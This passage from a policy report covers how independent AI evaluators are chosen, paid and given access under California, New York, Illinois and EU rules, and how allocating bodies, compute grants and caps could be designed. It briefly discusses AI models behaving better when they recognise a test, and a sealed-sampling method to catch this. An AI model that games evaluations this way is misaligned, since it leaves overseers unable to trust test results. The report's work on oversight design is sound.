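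Newsom moved up the timetable for both laws in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to open the registry.

### Duties on developers in the American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the leading developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

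SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none. The original bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped that requirement to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

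A violation of SB 53 carries a fine of up to $1 million. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in about 18 hours, and the leading companies do so much faster. The fine matters mostly because it brings embarrassment and the attorney general's attention.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. From January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act does not require an outside audit.

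Illinois is the exception, because SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028, the kind of duty that California dropped. NPR reported in the autumn that no law required third-party evaluations, and none will be due in Illinois for more than a year. Developers there will presumably choose their own auditors, since Mondaq calls California the first state to regulate who may audit AI. That would put Illinois in roughly the same position as Gujarat before the experiment, except that AI companies can afford thorough audits.

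In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The bill has support from both parties, but it has not become law and gives evaluators no rights. Congress could also use a federal law to override state laws, which would leave evaluators worse off if the federal requirements were weaker.

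### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest power over access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, if the developer's documents do not show whether the developer complies with the act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", which are serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

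The Commission can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, whom the developer does not choose. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, and it can ask for the source code. Its request must include the reasons, the deadline for providing access and the fine for refusing. Before making the request, the Commission may discuss with the developer how the access will work.

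The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. They form a scientific panel that advises on general-purpose models and can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous one. The Commission can choose its evaluators from this panel or from outside it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's fine for a violation of SB 53. Under the compliance condition, a fine that large could secure access even if the developer thought the Commission was unlikely to impose it.

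A fine could still come too late. The Commission took well over a year to fine X after its preliminary findings, and a developer might release several models in that time. Article 92 is also about the model, and does not clearly entitle an evaluator to sit among a developer's staff and ask them questions, as METR does at Anthropic. Lawyers disagree about how far the act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

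The power also does not help a private evaluator that wants to investigate on its own initiative. METR, for example, could not use Article 92 to demand access from a company unless the Commission had appointed it. The Commission itself decides who gets access, as an allocating body would, and a private body could at most suggest evaluators.

#### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models but lets them do so in-house. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice to help developers comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as do their own tests.

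The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first applies if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The second applies if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The second exception is reasonable when there are so few evaluators, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

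Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission in another way that it complies with the act, which may take more work and invite more questions. This gives developers some reason to sign, but they still select the evaluator and normally pay it.

Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggests that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest companies. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that an international framework can make much progress before the United States has its own.

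### California's recommendations of November 2026

In his September order, Newsom also asked whether the state should go beyond its lists of auditors by making large developers host IVOs in their offices for periodic audits and by having IVOs verify the safety reports that companies file. The Government Operations Agency consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Hadfield has long argued for "regulatory markets", in which government licenses private regulators and requires companies to hire one.

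The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report only makes recommendations, which bind nobody unless the legislature acts. If the legislature enacted these measures, developers could no longer ignore the auditors that SB 813 recognises.

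#### Licensing and assignment

CalMatters reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or technical expertise. A licence would be worth much more than the present designation if developers had to be audited, so the threat of losing it should discourage auditors from writing flattering reports.

Revoking an evaluator's licence could be awkward, however. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom has campaigned for IVO laws, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. If California had licensed five and removed one, the other four would have to take over its audits, perhaps in the middle of a training run. Officials might tolerate a mediocre evaluator for the same reason that health officials seldom expel a hospital.

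The experts also suggest that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. An evaluator that got its next assignment from the state would feel less of this pressure, because it could offend one developer and still have work.

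This is the closest any American government has come to proposing an allocating body with legal force, but "consider" is a weak commitment to the most important change in auditors' incentives. A law would also have to specify when a developer may object to an evaluator, which records it must produce and who pays. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool.

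#### Who reads the findings

An assigned evaluator would be of limited use to the state if officials could not read its findings. Officials do not routinely receive audit results under either of the 2026 laws. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company. Under SB 813, an IVO sends the state an annual report on its methods and funding. It can redact that report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the redactions and keep the redacted material for five years.

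A law that gave regulators the unredacted findings would reduce the harm from redactions like those at Anthropic. An official could compare the public and private versions and ask whether a redaction protected a secret. Developers would reasonably worry about leaks, because thieves could also target the state. Officials could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company instead of keeping copies.

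#### A surcharge for CalCompute

The report proposes funding CalCompute, a public computing cluster, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan the cluster, and the state's plan is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign.

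The surcharge would link audits to compute grants, but it might not buy much compute. If developers paid auditors $20 million a year and the state added 10%, it would collect $2 million. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would rent a million GPU-hours, which is less than the largest award in Britain. METR's risk assessments would add nothing, because METR doesn't charge for them. A charge on developers' revenue or computing power would raise more and would not increase the price of paid audits relative to free ones.

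#### Emergency shutdowns and limits on automated research

The report's strongest proposals apply directly to developers. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and companies would have to demonstrate in advance that they could shut their systems down. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, which would help evaluators who rely on what staff tell them.

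The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input, and require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. These two proposals come close to a compulsory cap on compute, although the state would limit only one use of it and not the total. Evaluators could help by checking whether developers report their research compute honestly.

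California's evaluators would be in much the same position as INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, if the officials who received their findings had the power to order shutdowns and were willing to use it.

#### Objections

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report move the discussion of independent evaluation forward. His comment was friendly but not an endorsement of state assignment.

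The Chamber of Commerce's earlier complaint about missing standards applies even more to compulsory audits, and some evaluation researchers share the worry. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. A state licence could therefore give weak tests more authority than they deserve. But Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about safety. The immaturity of the science is also mainly a reason to delay pass marks, and a state could require access now and set those later.

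O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that a legal requirement can make it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes in a company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong requirements can prevent tests that are just for show. Both could be right, because a company may cooperate more willingly with an evaluator it invited but show that evaluator less than it would show one it couldn't refuse. The access agreements of 2026 can't settle this, because the companies invited every evaluator involved.

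The report also deals only with catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its coauthors answer that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to test for other harms later. This seems likely for licensing, but testing for those harms takes different skills, and an expert on sabotage by AI agents may know little about children's mental health.

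Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Becerra promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", so those proposals probably have a better chance of becoming law soon than the proposal to assign evaluators.

### Who holds which power

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The last column covers only a developer that refuses an outside evaluator.

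| Instrument | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can compel access | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Developer | Left open | Nobody | None |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an IVO | Developer may pay at market rates | Nobody | None |
| California AB 1405 | Developer, from registered auditors once the ban starts in 2029 | Left to the parties | Nobody | None |
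| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer, if it wants an evaluator | Left open | Nobody | None, though breaking the reporting duties can bring fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | The state can require an audit from 2028 | None yet, because no audit is due |
| FRONTIER Act | Not yet law | Not yet law | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | Commission | Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
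| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Normally the developer | Nobody under the code itself | No separate fine, but closer scrutiny under the AI Act |
| California's November recommendations | Possibly state officials | Developer, with a surcharge for CalCompute | Nobody until the legislature acts | None until the legislature acts |

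## How to design a body for compute or audit allocation

If California's legislators let officials assign evaluators, somebody will have to write rules on who picks the evaluators, who pays them, what they may publish and what happens when a developer refuses an evaluator. A private allocating body would need the same rules and would also have to persuade developers to agree to them.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most complete set of institutions so far. It divides the work so that no institution checks its own compliance. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified and review their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access. Many of these institutions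 do not exist yet. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit overseer of AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and inspect audits, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat one. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It would have no power over developers, and deciding who audits whom is not among its proposed duties, so it would complement an allocating body rather than replace one.

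### Members and the board

An audit body can start with a single developer, because an honest audit of one company is useful even if its rivals refuse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examines fifty older mechanisms of control, such as football referees and trading halts on stock exchanges, and finds that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. A list of mechanisms that caught on can't show how many small starts failed. The paper recommends that developers begin by publishing who can stop a risky decision and who outside the company checks it. Later, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop such a decision, and a law would follow. Publishing this information takes little effort, so it is a realistic first step, but it doesn't give anyone new power to stop a developer.

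A member that can leave at a month's notice will probably leave when it draws an evaluator it dislikes. Two years' notice would cover most of a model's development, but it would put companies off joining. The body could instead ask for money in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, an outside panel that hears appeals about content on its platforms. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. A developer that prepaid its share of an audit fund this way could leave but could not take the money with it. The body would still need developers' goodwill for the next payment, as the Oversight Board needs Meta's.

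Developers will also want seats on the board. Giving them a majority would make it easier to get them to join, but others would trust the body less, and it might face the kind of antitrust case that North Carolina's dental board lost. Brundage and colleagues want many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members, so that no single government controls the body. Kalkar and colleagues would let developers and evaluators advise on technical requirements but not vote on who gets the work. That seems right for assignments, because a developer has an interest in each one. Developers would have less reason to join without a vote, so the body would need to offer them clear rules and a quick appeal instead.

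Board members also need protection from dismissal. At the Oversight Board, trustees with fixed terms must consent before anyone can end a member's contract. An allocating body could adopt the same rule so that a developer could not have a difficult member dismissed.

Capture can also be social. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that evaluators and AI company staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk. A board could pass every test of financial independence and still overlook the same dangers as the developers. Kalkar and colleagues think the field concentrates too much on catastrophic risk, and they want evaluators to examine ordinary uses as well, such as AI tutors in schools. Their concern is reasonable, but evaluators who are examining tutors can't also be examining leading developers' most dangerous models. A new body could start by recruiting board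 members who have done inspections in other fields, which would take no AI evaluators away from their work.

### Who pays

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits. The money could come from insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry. They don't yet recommend any of these options because there is so little evidence on how well they work. Insurers have the best reason to want an accurate audit, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, so insurers have less reason to pay for research into disasters that would cost far more.

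A levy covers more of the risk and is simpler to run. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could start the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it, partly to reduce antitrust concerns.

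A company could stop paying a voluntary levy after a bad report, so Kalkar and colleagues want a law that compels payment. American companies already pay compulsory fees to support the PCAOB, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards government review of their products. A private body could not impose such fees, so its best option is probably to collect payment in advance.

Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward a lenient report with another assignment.

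They would also have evaluators bid for each job, with price considered only after competence. A flat rate would be simpler at first. It worked as part of the Gujarat scheme, and a short audit leaves no time for bidding. But a flat rate gives evaluators no reason to find cheaper methods.

### What keeps evaluators honest

Reputation alone may not be enough to keep auditors honest. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that reputation works when an auditor has many clients and would lose more from one scandal than it could gain from one fee. It fails when a single client provides most of an auditor's income or when outsiders cannot tell a bad audit from a good one. Many AI evaluators are also too new to have much reputation to lose.

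Strict liability would make evaluators pay for harm even if they had been careful. Langenbucher rejects it for now because AI law still lacks agreed meanings for basic terms such as "fairness", so an evaluator could not know how to avoid liability and might do a lot of wasteful checking. Brundage and colleagues also worry that evaluators would refuse to assess the riskiest systems. Langenbucher prefers accreditation and independence rules like those for the EU's notified bodies. These would help exclude incompetent evaluators, but the breast implant scandal shows that an accredited certifier can still miss fraud by a company that pays it.

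Brundage and colleagues suggest more specific rules. An audit's leader should hold no direct stake in the audited company. People who move between a developer and an auditor should wait before working on that developer's audits, though someone who recently left a developer could still do a narrow technical job under another person's direction. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than about 10% or 15% of its fees, but this limit may be too strict for AI because there are so few leading developers. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling advice on how to fix the problems they find.

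Evaluators also need protection against retaliation. Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, told a 2024 workshop that auditors lack it, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. An allocating body could help by guaranteeing a team its next assignment even if a developer complained about the team's last report.

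### An allocation by lot

Suppose six evaluation organisations, A to F, each offer an allocating body two people for five weeks, for a total of 60 evaluator-weeks. Three imaginary developers, Kestrel, Heron and Finch, have joined the body. Its board gives them risk weights of 3, 2 and 1 respectively, using published criteria such as what their models can do and how freely they use those models internally.

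The weights add up to 6, so each point is worth 10 weeks. Kestrel gets 30 weeks (three teams), Heron gets 20 (two teams), and Finch gets 10 (one team). Each team has 25 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the AEF-1 standard suggests.

Next, the body rules out assignments with conflicts of interest. A's director owns shares in Kestrel, and B recently advised Kestrel on security, so neither can audit it. C cannot audit Heron, its largest customer. The six teams could be assigned in 60 ways, and these three conflicts leave 10. The body draws one of the 10 at random, which sends C, D and E to Kestrel, A and F to Heron, and B to Finch.

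It has to draw a complete allocation. If it filled one place at a time, Finch might draw A and Kestrel might draw D, E and F. Heron would then be left with B and C, and C has a conflict.

Choosing evaluators by lot prevents a developer or a friendly board member from steering the choice, but it ignores differences in skill. Kalkar and colleagues would qualify evaluators for particular kinds of work, so the body could hold a separate draw for biological risks, for example. They would let a developer challenge an evaluator only for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

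The example also shows that a small field of evaluators leaves few possible allocations. If E also had a conflict with Kestrel, only three allocations would remain, and Kestrel would know in advance that it was getting C, D and F. If F had one too, the body could not fill Kestrel's places. It would have to leave some weeks unused, accept a minor conflict and disclose it, or find more evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating advanced AI, and suggest training academics to do some of the work. That is sensible, but it won't add a seventh experienced team within a month.

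At $20,000 per evaluator-week, the audits would cost $1.2 million. Rechecks would add a quarter, for a total of $1.5 million. Under the spending-based levy that Koivula and Tlaie propose, a developer that spent $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, enough to fund six such rounds. Funding is therefore a smaller problem than finding evaluators. The body should base the levy on spending so that a developer cannot cut its bill by arguing for a lower risk weight.

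### Secrets and publication

If the body drew new lots every five weeks, each team would soon have seen inside all three developers. It could instead keep a team at one developer for two years and then move it. Two years is long enough to learn how a company works, but it also gives the team time to become too friendly with the company, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period. A waiting period before a team moved to a rival would reduce leaks further, but would leave the body even fewer teams to draw from.

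Kalkar and colleagues propose secure environments that restrict copying and security checks on evaluators. An evaluator that mishandled secrets would lose its official status and could face legal action. A developer that objected to a request for information would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make the final decision, so the developer could not withhold a training record just by calling it sensitive.

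If the record never arrived, the evaluator could report "insufficient evidence" as its finding, so a developer could not pass by hiding information. The body should also announce its members and assignments before each round, so that a developer could not withdraw quietly after a bad private report, as it could have in METR's pilot.

Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the developer and the body that oversees evaluators, and to a regulator or court if somebody had to act on it. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator examined, the result and its limits. Langenbucher similarly proposes a short certificate or score for each company, with evaluators' methods and standards published in aggregate. A short certificate protects secrets but can mislead people who assume it covers more than it does. It can also go out of date within weeks, so Brundage and colleagues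 want a certificate to lapse or drop to a lower level when the system changes significantly.

### Tests that a model cannot recognise

Even an independent evaluator can get a false result if a model behaves better during tests. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that an independent adjudicator judge a secret sample of the system's real work. Before the work begins, the adjudicator randomly selects which tasks will count and publishes a coded record that hides the selection but prevents the adjudicator from changing it later. After the system has done its normal work, the adjudicator reveals the selection and judges those tasks.

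In one of his calculations, a system fails 6% of tasks when the limit is 5%. The audit covers 400 tasks and allows at most 11 failures. With a sealed sample, the system would fail about 24 tasks on average and pass the audit 0.2% of the time. But if it recognises every test and then fails 60% less often, it would fail only about 10 and pass 74% of the time.

These figures come from a mathematical model, and deVadoss tested no real AI system. The method also requires someone to read real users' work, which METR's arrangement at Anthropic excludes. It is better at detecting common errors than rare disasters. If a system did something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a sample of 400 would have about a 0.04% chance of including it. An allocating body could use sealed samples for products already in use, but it would still need people to examine training and internal systems.

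### Researchers whom nobody assigned

Some useful investigators will never be on the body's list. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposes a review board to develop norms for giving outside researchers access to models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) recommends that developers offer access through a programme that reviews proposals independently, transparently and in good time. It also recommends that developers promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, not to limit research because it might hurt the company, and to restore wrongly suspended accounts.

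The paper reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI improved their chances of access, and that others sometimes heard nothing back. It also describes an artist whom Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly suspended after he investigated whether its system copied existing work. The evidence on favouritism is only suggestive because it comes from informal conversations, and company policies have changed since. But an allocating body could easily provide the independent reviewers, who would approve a request or give written reasons for refusing it. A different reviewer would hear any appeal. This arrangement requires less trust from a developer than embedding an evaluator does, because many of these researchers only want to test a model without losing their accounts.

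### When a developer refuses

Suppose Kestrel refuses to admit C, D and E. The body needs to act quickly, because leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite. If the dispute took a year, the model in question would be obsolete. The steps below take 40 working days, or about two months.

| Working day | What the body does | Without a government backer | With a government backer |
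|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Arbitrator rules on Kestrel's objection | Kestrel has broken its contract if it still refuses, but a court may take months | An agency confirms the assignment, so Kestrel now has a legal duty |
| 10 | Sends a private notice with a deadline | Kestrel risks bad publicity | A daily fine will start at the deadline |
| 15 | Publishes the refusal | Customers and staff may object | They may object, and the fine begins |
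| 25 | Suspends Kestrel's certificate and informs insurers and buyers | Each decides whether to raise prices or stop buying | Government departments also stop new purchases |
| 40 | Declares a serious breach and keeps the prepaid levy | Kestrel carries on without a certificate | The agency can impose the full fine or delay a release |

The early steps are private or mild because some refusals will be honest mistakes. For example, Kestrel might know that someone on team D was about to join a rival. If the arbitrator accepted this, the body would redraw the allocation privately.

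An appeal should review the evidence, not just let a developer retake a failed test. deVadoss simulated 24 successive applications for a certificate, in which some systems failed exactly at the legal limit. When the test and its margin for error stayed the same each time, 23% of the simulations produced at least one false certificate. A body that allows repeat tests therefore has to make them stricter or limit their number.

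The body should not expel Kestrel, at least during its notice period, because expulsion would release Kestrel from the duty it had just broken. It also should not give Kestrel's 30 weeks to Heron and Finch, who would then face extra inspections because Kestrel had refused. It could pay C, D and E to examine Kestrel's public products and publish what they could not establish.

An example with invented figures shows how a government backer can change Kestrel's decision. Suppose admitting the teams would cost Kestrel $30 million in staff time and risk to its secrets. Refusing would cost it $20 million, made up of $10 million in sales lost without the certificate, $5 million in prepaid fees and $5 million from bad publicity, so it refuses. If a government backer has a 20% chance of imposing a $100 million fine, the expected cost of refusing rises to $40 million, and Kestrel admits the teams.

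The same fine would not be enough if Kestrel expected the evaluators to find something that would delay a model worth $300 million. At a 20% chance, the fine would have to be $1.4 billion, close to the most that the European Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €50 billion. A private body could never collect that much by contract.

Insurers and large customers could supply some of the enforcement power that an allocating body lacks. deVadoss wants cloud companies, app stores, payment companies and insurers to demand evidence of compliance before they serve an AI company. Each can penalize the company without waiting for a court. He acknowledges that this would make them the real enforcers and leaves open who would supervise them. An allocating body should therefore send them the facts and let each decide separately. An agreement to boycott Kestrel would be legally risky, especially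 if Kestrel's competitors had helped write it.

### Designing a compute grant

A body that allocates its own compute can be much simpler, because it can cut off access itself. The main design problem is favouritism. Kalkar and colleagues' rules for assigning evaluators would also work here: a committee of several people who serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and do not vote on applications from their associates. Companies that donate machines could advise on technical matters but should not choose the projects.

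Reviewers can usually spot a hopeless proposal, but they may struggle to rank proposals of similar quality. The body could therefore set a minimum standard and draw lots among proposals close to the cutoff. This would save time and discourage lobbying, though a few excellent projects would lose by chance.

An allocation body can handle appeals more easily if it holds some compute in reserve. It might keep back 1 million of 10 million GPU-hours, for example. An applicant who won an appeal could then start at once, without taking hours from anyone else. If nobody won an appeal, the body could give the hours to evaluators with urgent work, who would then not have to rely on free credits from the developer they were investigating. However, some machines might stand idle while the body waited.

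As sanctions, the body could pause a project, ask for an explanation, reduce its compute hours and finally close the account. It should publish its reasons for serious penalties but keep unpublished research confidential. Applicants can leave at any time, since the body loses nothing by getting its machines back.

### Designing a compute cap

An audit can start with one developer, but a cap agreement should take effect only once it binds every leading developer. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, each company can slow itself down but cannot slow the others. The drawback is that one developer can block the scheme by refusing to join.

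Suppliers could solve part of this problem. Suppose Kestrel, Heron and Finch each have 100,000 chips. Kestrel rents 90,000 of them, Heron rents 50,000 and Finch owns all of its chips. If every cloud company cooperated, suppliers could enforce the cap on 140,000 of the 300,000 chips. But Finch could ignore the cap completely. Kestrel and Heron would then have good reason to demand an end to it, so enforcing the cap on almost half the chips might be little better than enforcing it on none.

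The body should decide in advance what triggers a cap. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move by a preset amount. A cap might begin when a particular test shows that a model has a dangerous ability before its developer has suitable safeguards. A fixed trigger leaves less room for lobbying during a crisis. But the body may choose the wrong test, so the cap should expire after a set period unless the body publishes evidence for renewing it.

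Somebody also needs to check that the power to stop training works. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop as only a claim until somebody has used or tested it. The body could hold a drill in which each developer halts training on a small part of its cluster for a day while inspectors watch. This would cost little and might reveal that nobody on site has the authority to halt training.

Developers should not run a body like this, because of the antitrust risk. A government could appoint its board, or an agency could approve every cap after hearing from developers and the public, but either would make the body slower and more political.

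### One body or several

A single organisation could use its evaluators to check reported compute and make audits a condition of its grants. It would need only one office, one security team and one levy.

The risks are larger, particularly if the body also sets caps. An engineer may speak frankly to an evaluator whose report could lead to a repair, but say much less if the report could shut down the company's largest cluster. Developers would also try harder to influence the body's board. An antitrust suit over a cap could freeze the money that pays for audits, as litigation froze AFRINIC's accounts.

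Combining grants and assignments is less dangerous, but it still gives one organisation a lot of power over evaluators. A team that complained about its assignment might fear losing the compute it needed for research. Giving each function to a separate body with its own board and budget would reduce this fear. The two bodies could still share an office and agree on a standard way to measure compute.

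A separate body should handle compute caps. It could ask the audit body for specific facts, such as how many operations a training run used, under rules that developers had seen in advance. The separate body would miss some useful information because evaluators would not pass on everything they heard, but developers would probably tell evaluators more.

### The least backing each decision needs

A body that grants compute needs reliable funding and control of the machines for as long as the grant lasts. It does not need legal power over the recipient, so a charity with its own cluster could run a programme.

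An assignment needs a signed contract and at least one outside backer that the developer cannot easily replace, such as a major insurer or a group of large customers that separately decide to accept only assigned evaluators. This backing may be enough for an ordinary audit of a company that sells to cautious businesses. If a developer doesn't need those customers, or expects the audit to delay a very valuable model, the body needs a law that requires the developer to admit the evaluator and show the relevant records. The penalty for refusing has to be large enough to matter and take effect before the model's release.

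A cap on compute needs the most enforcement power. Several leading developers own data centres, so a cap needs a law that binds all leading developers, inspectors who can enter the buildings, and officials who can stop the machines. If every leading developer instead rented nearly all its compute, the main cloud companies might be able to enforce a cap, provided that the law let them cooperate. Where leading developers work in different countries, each country's government has to enforce the cap, or the developers under it will push to have it removed.
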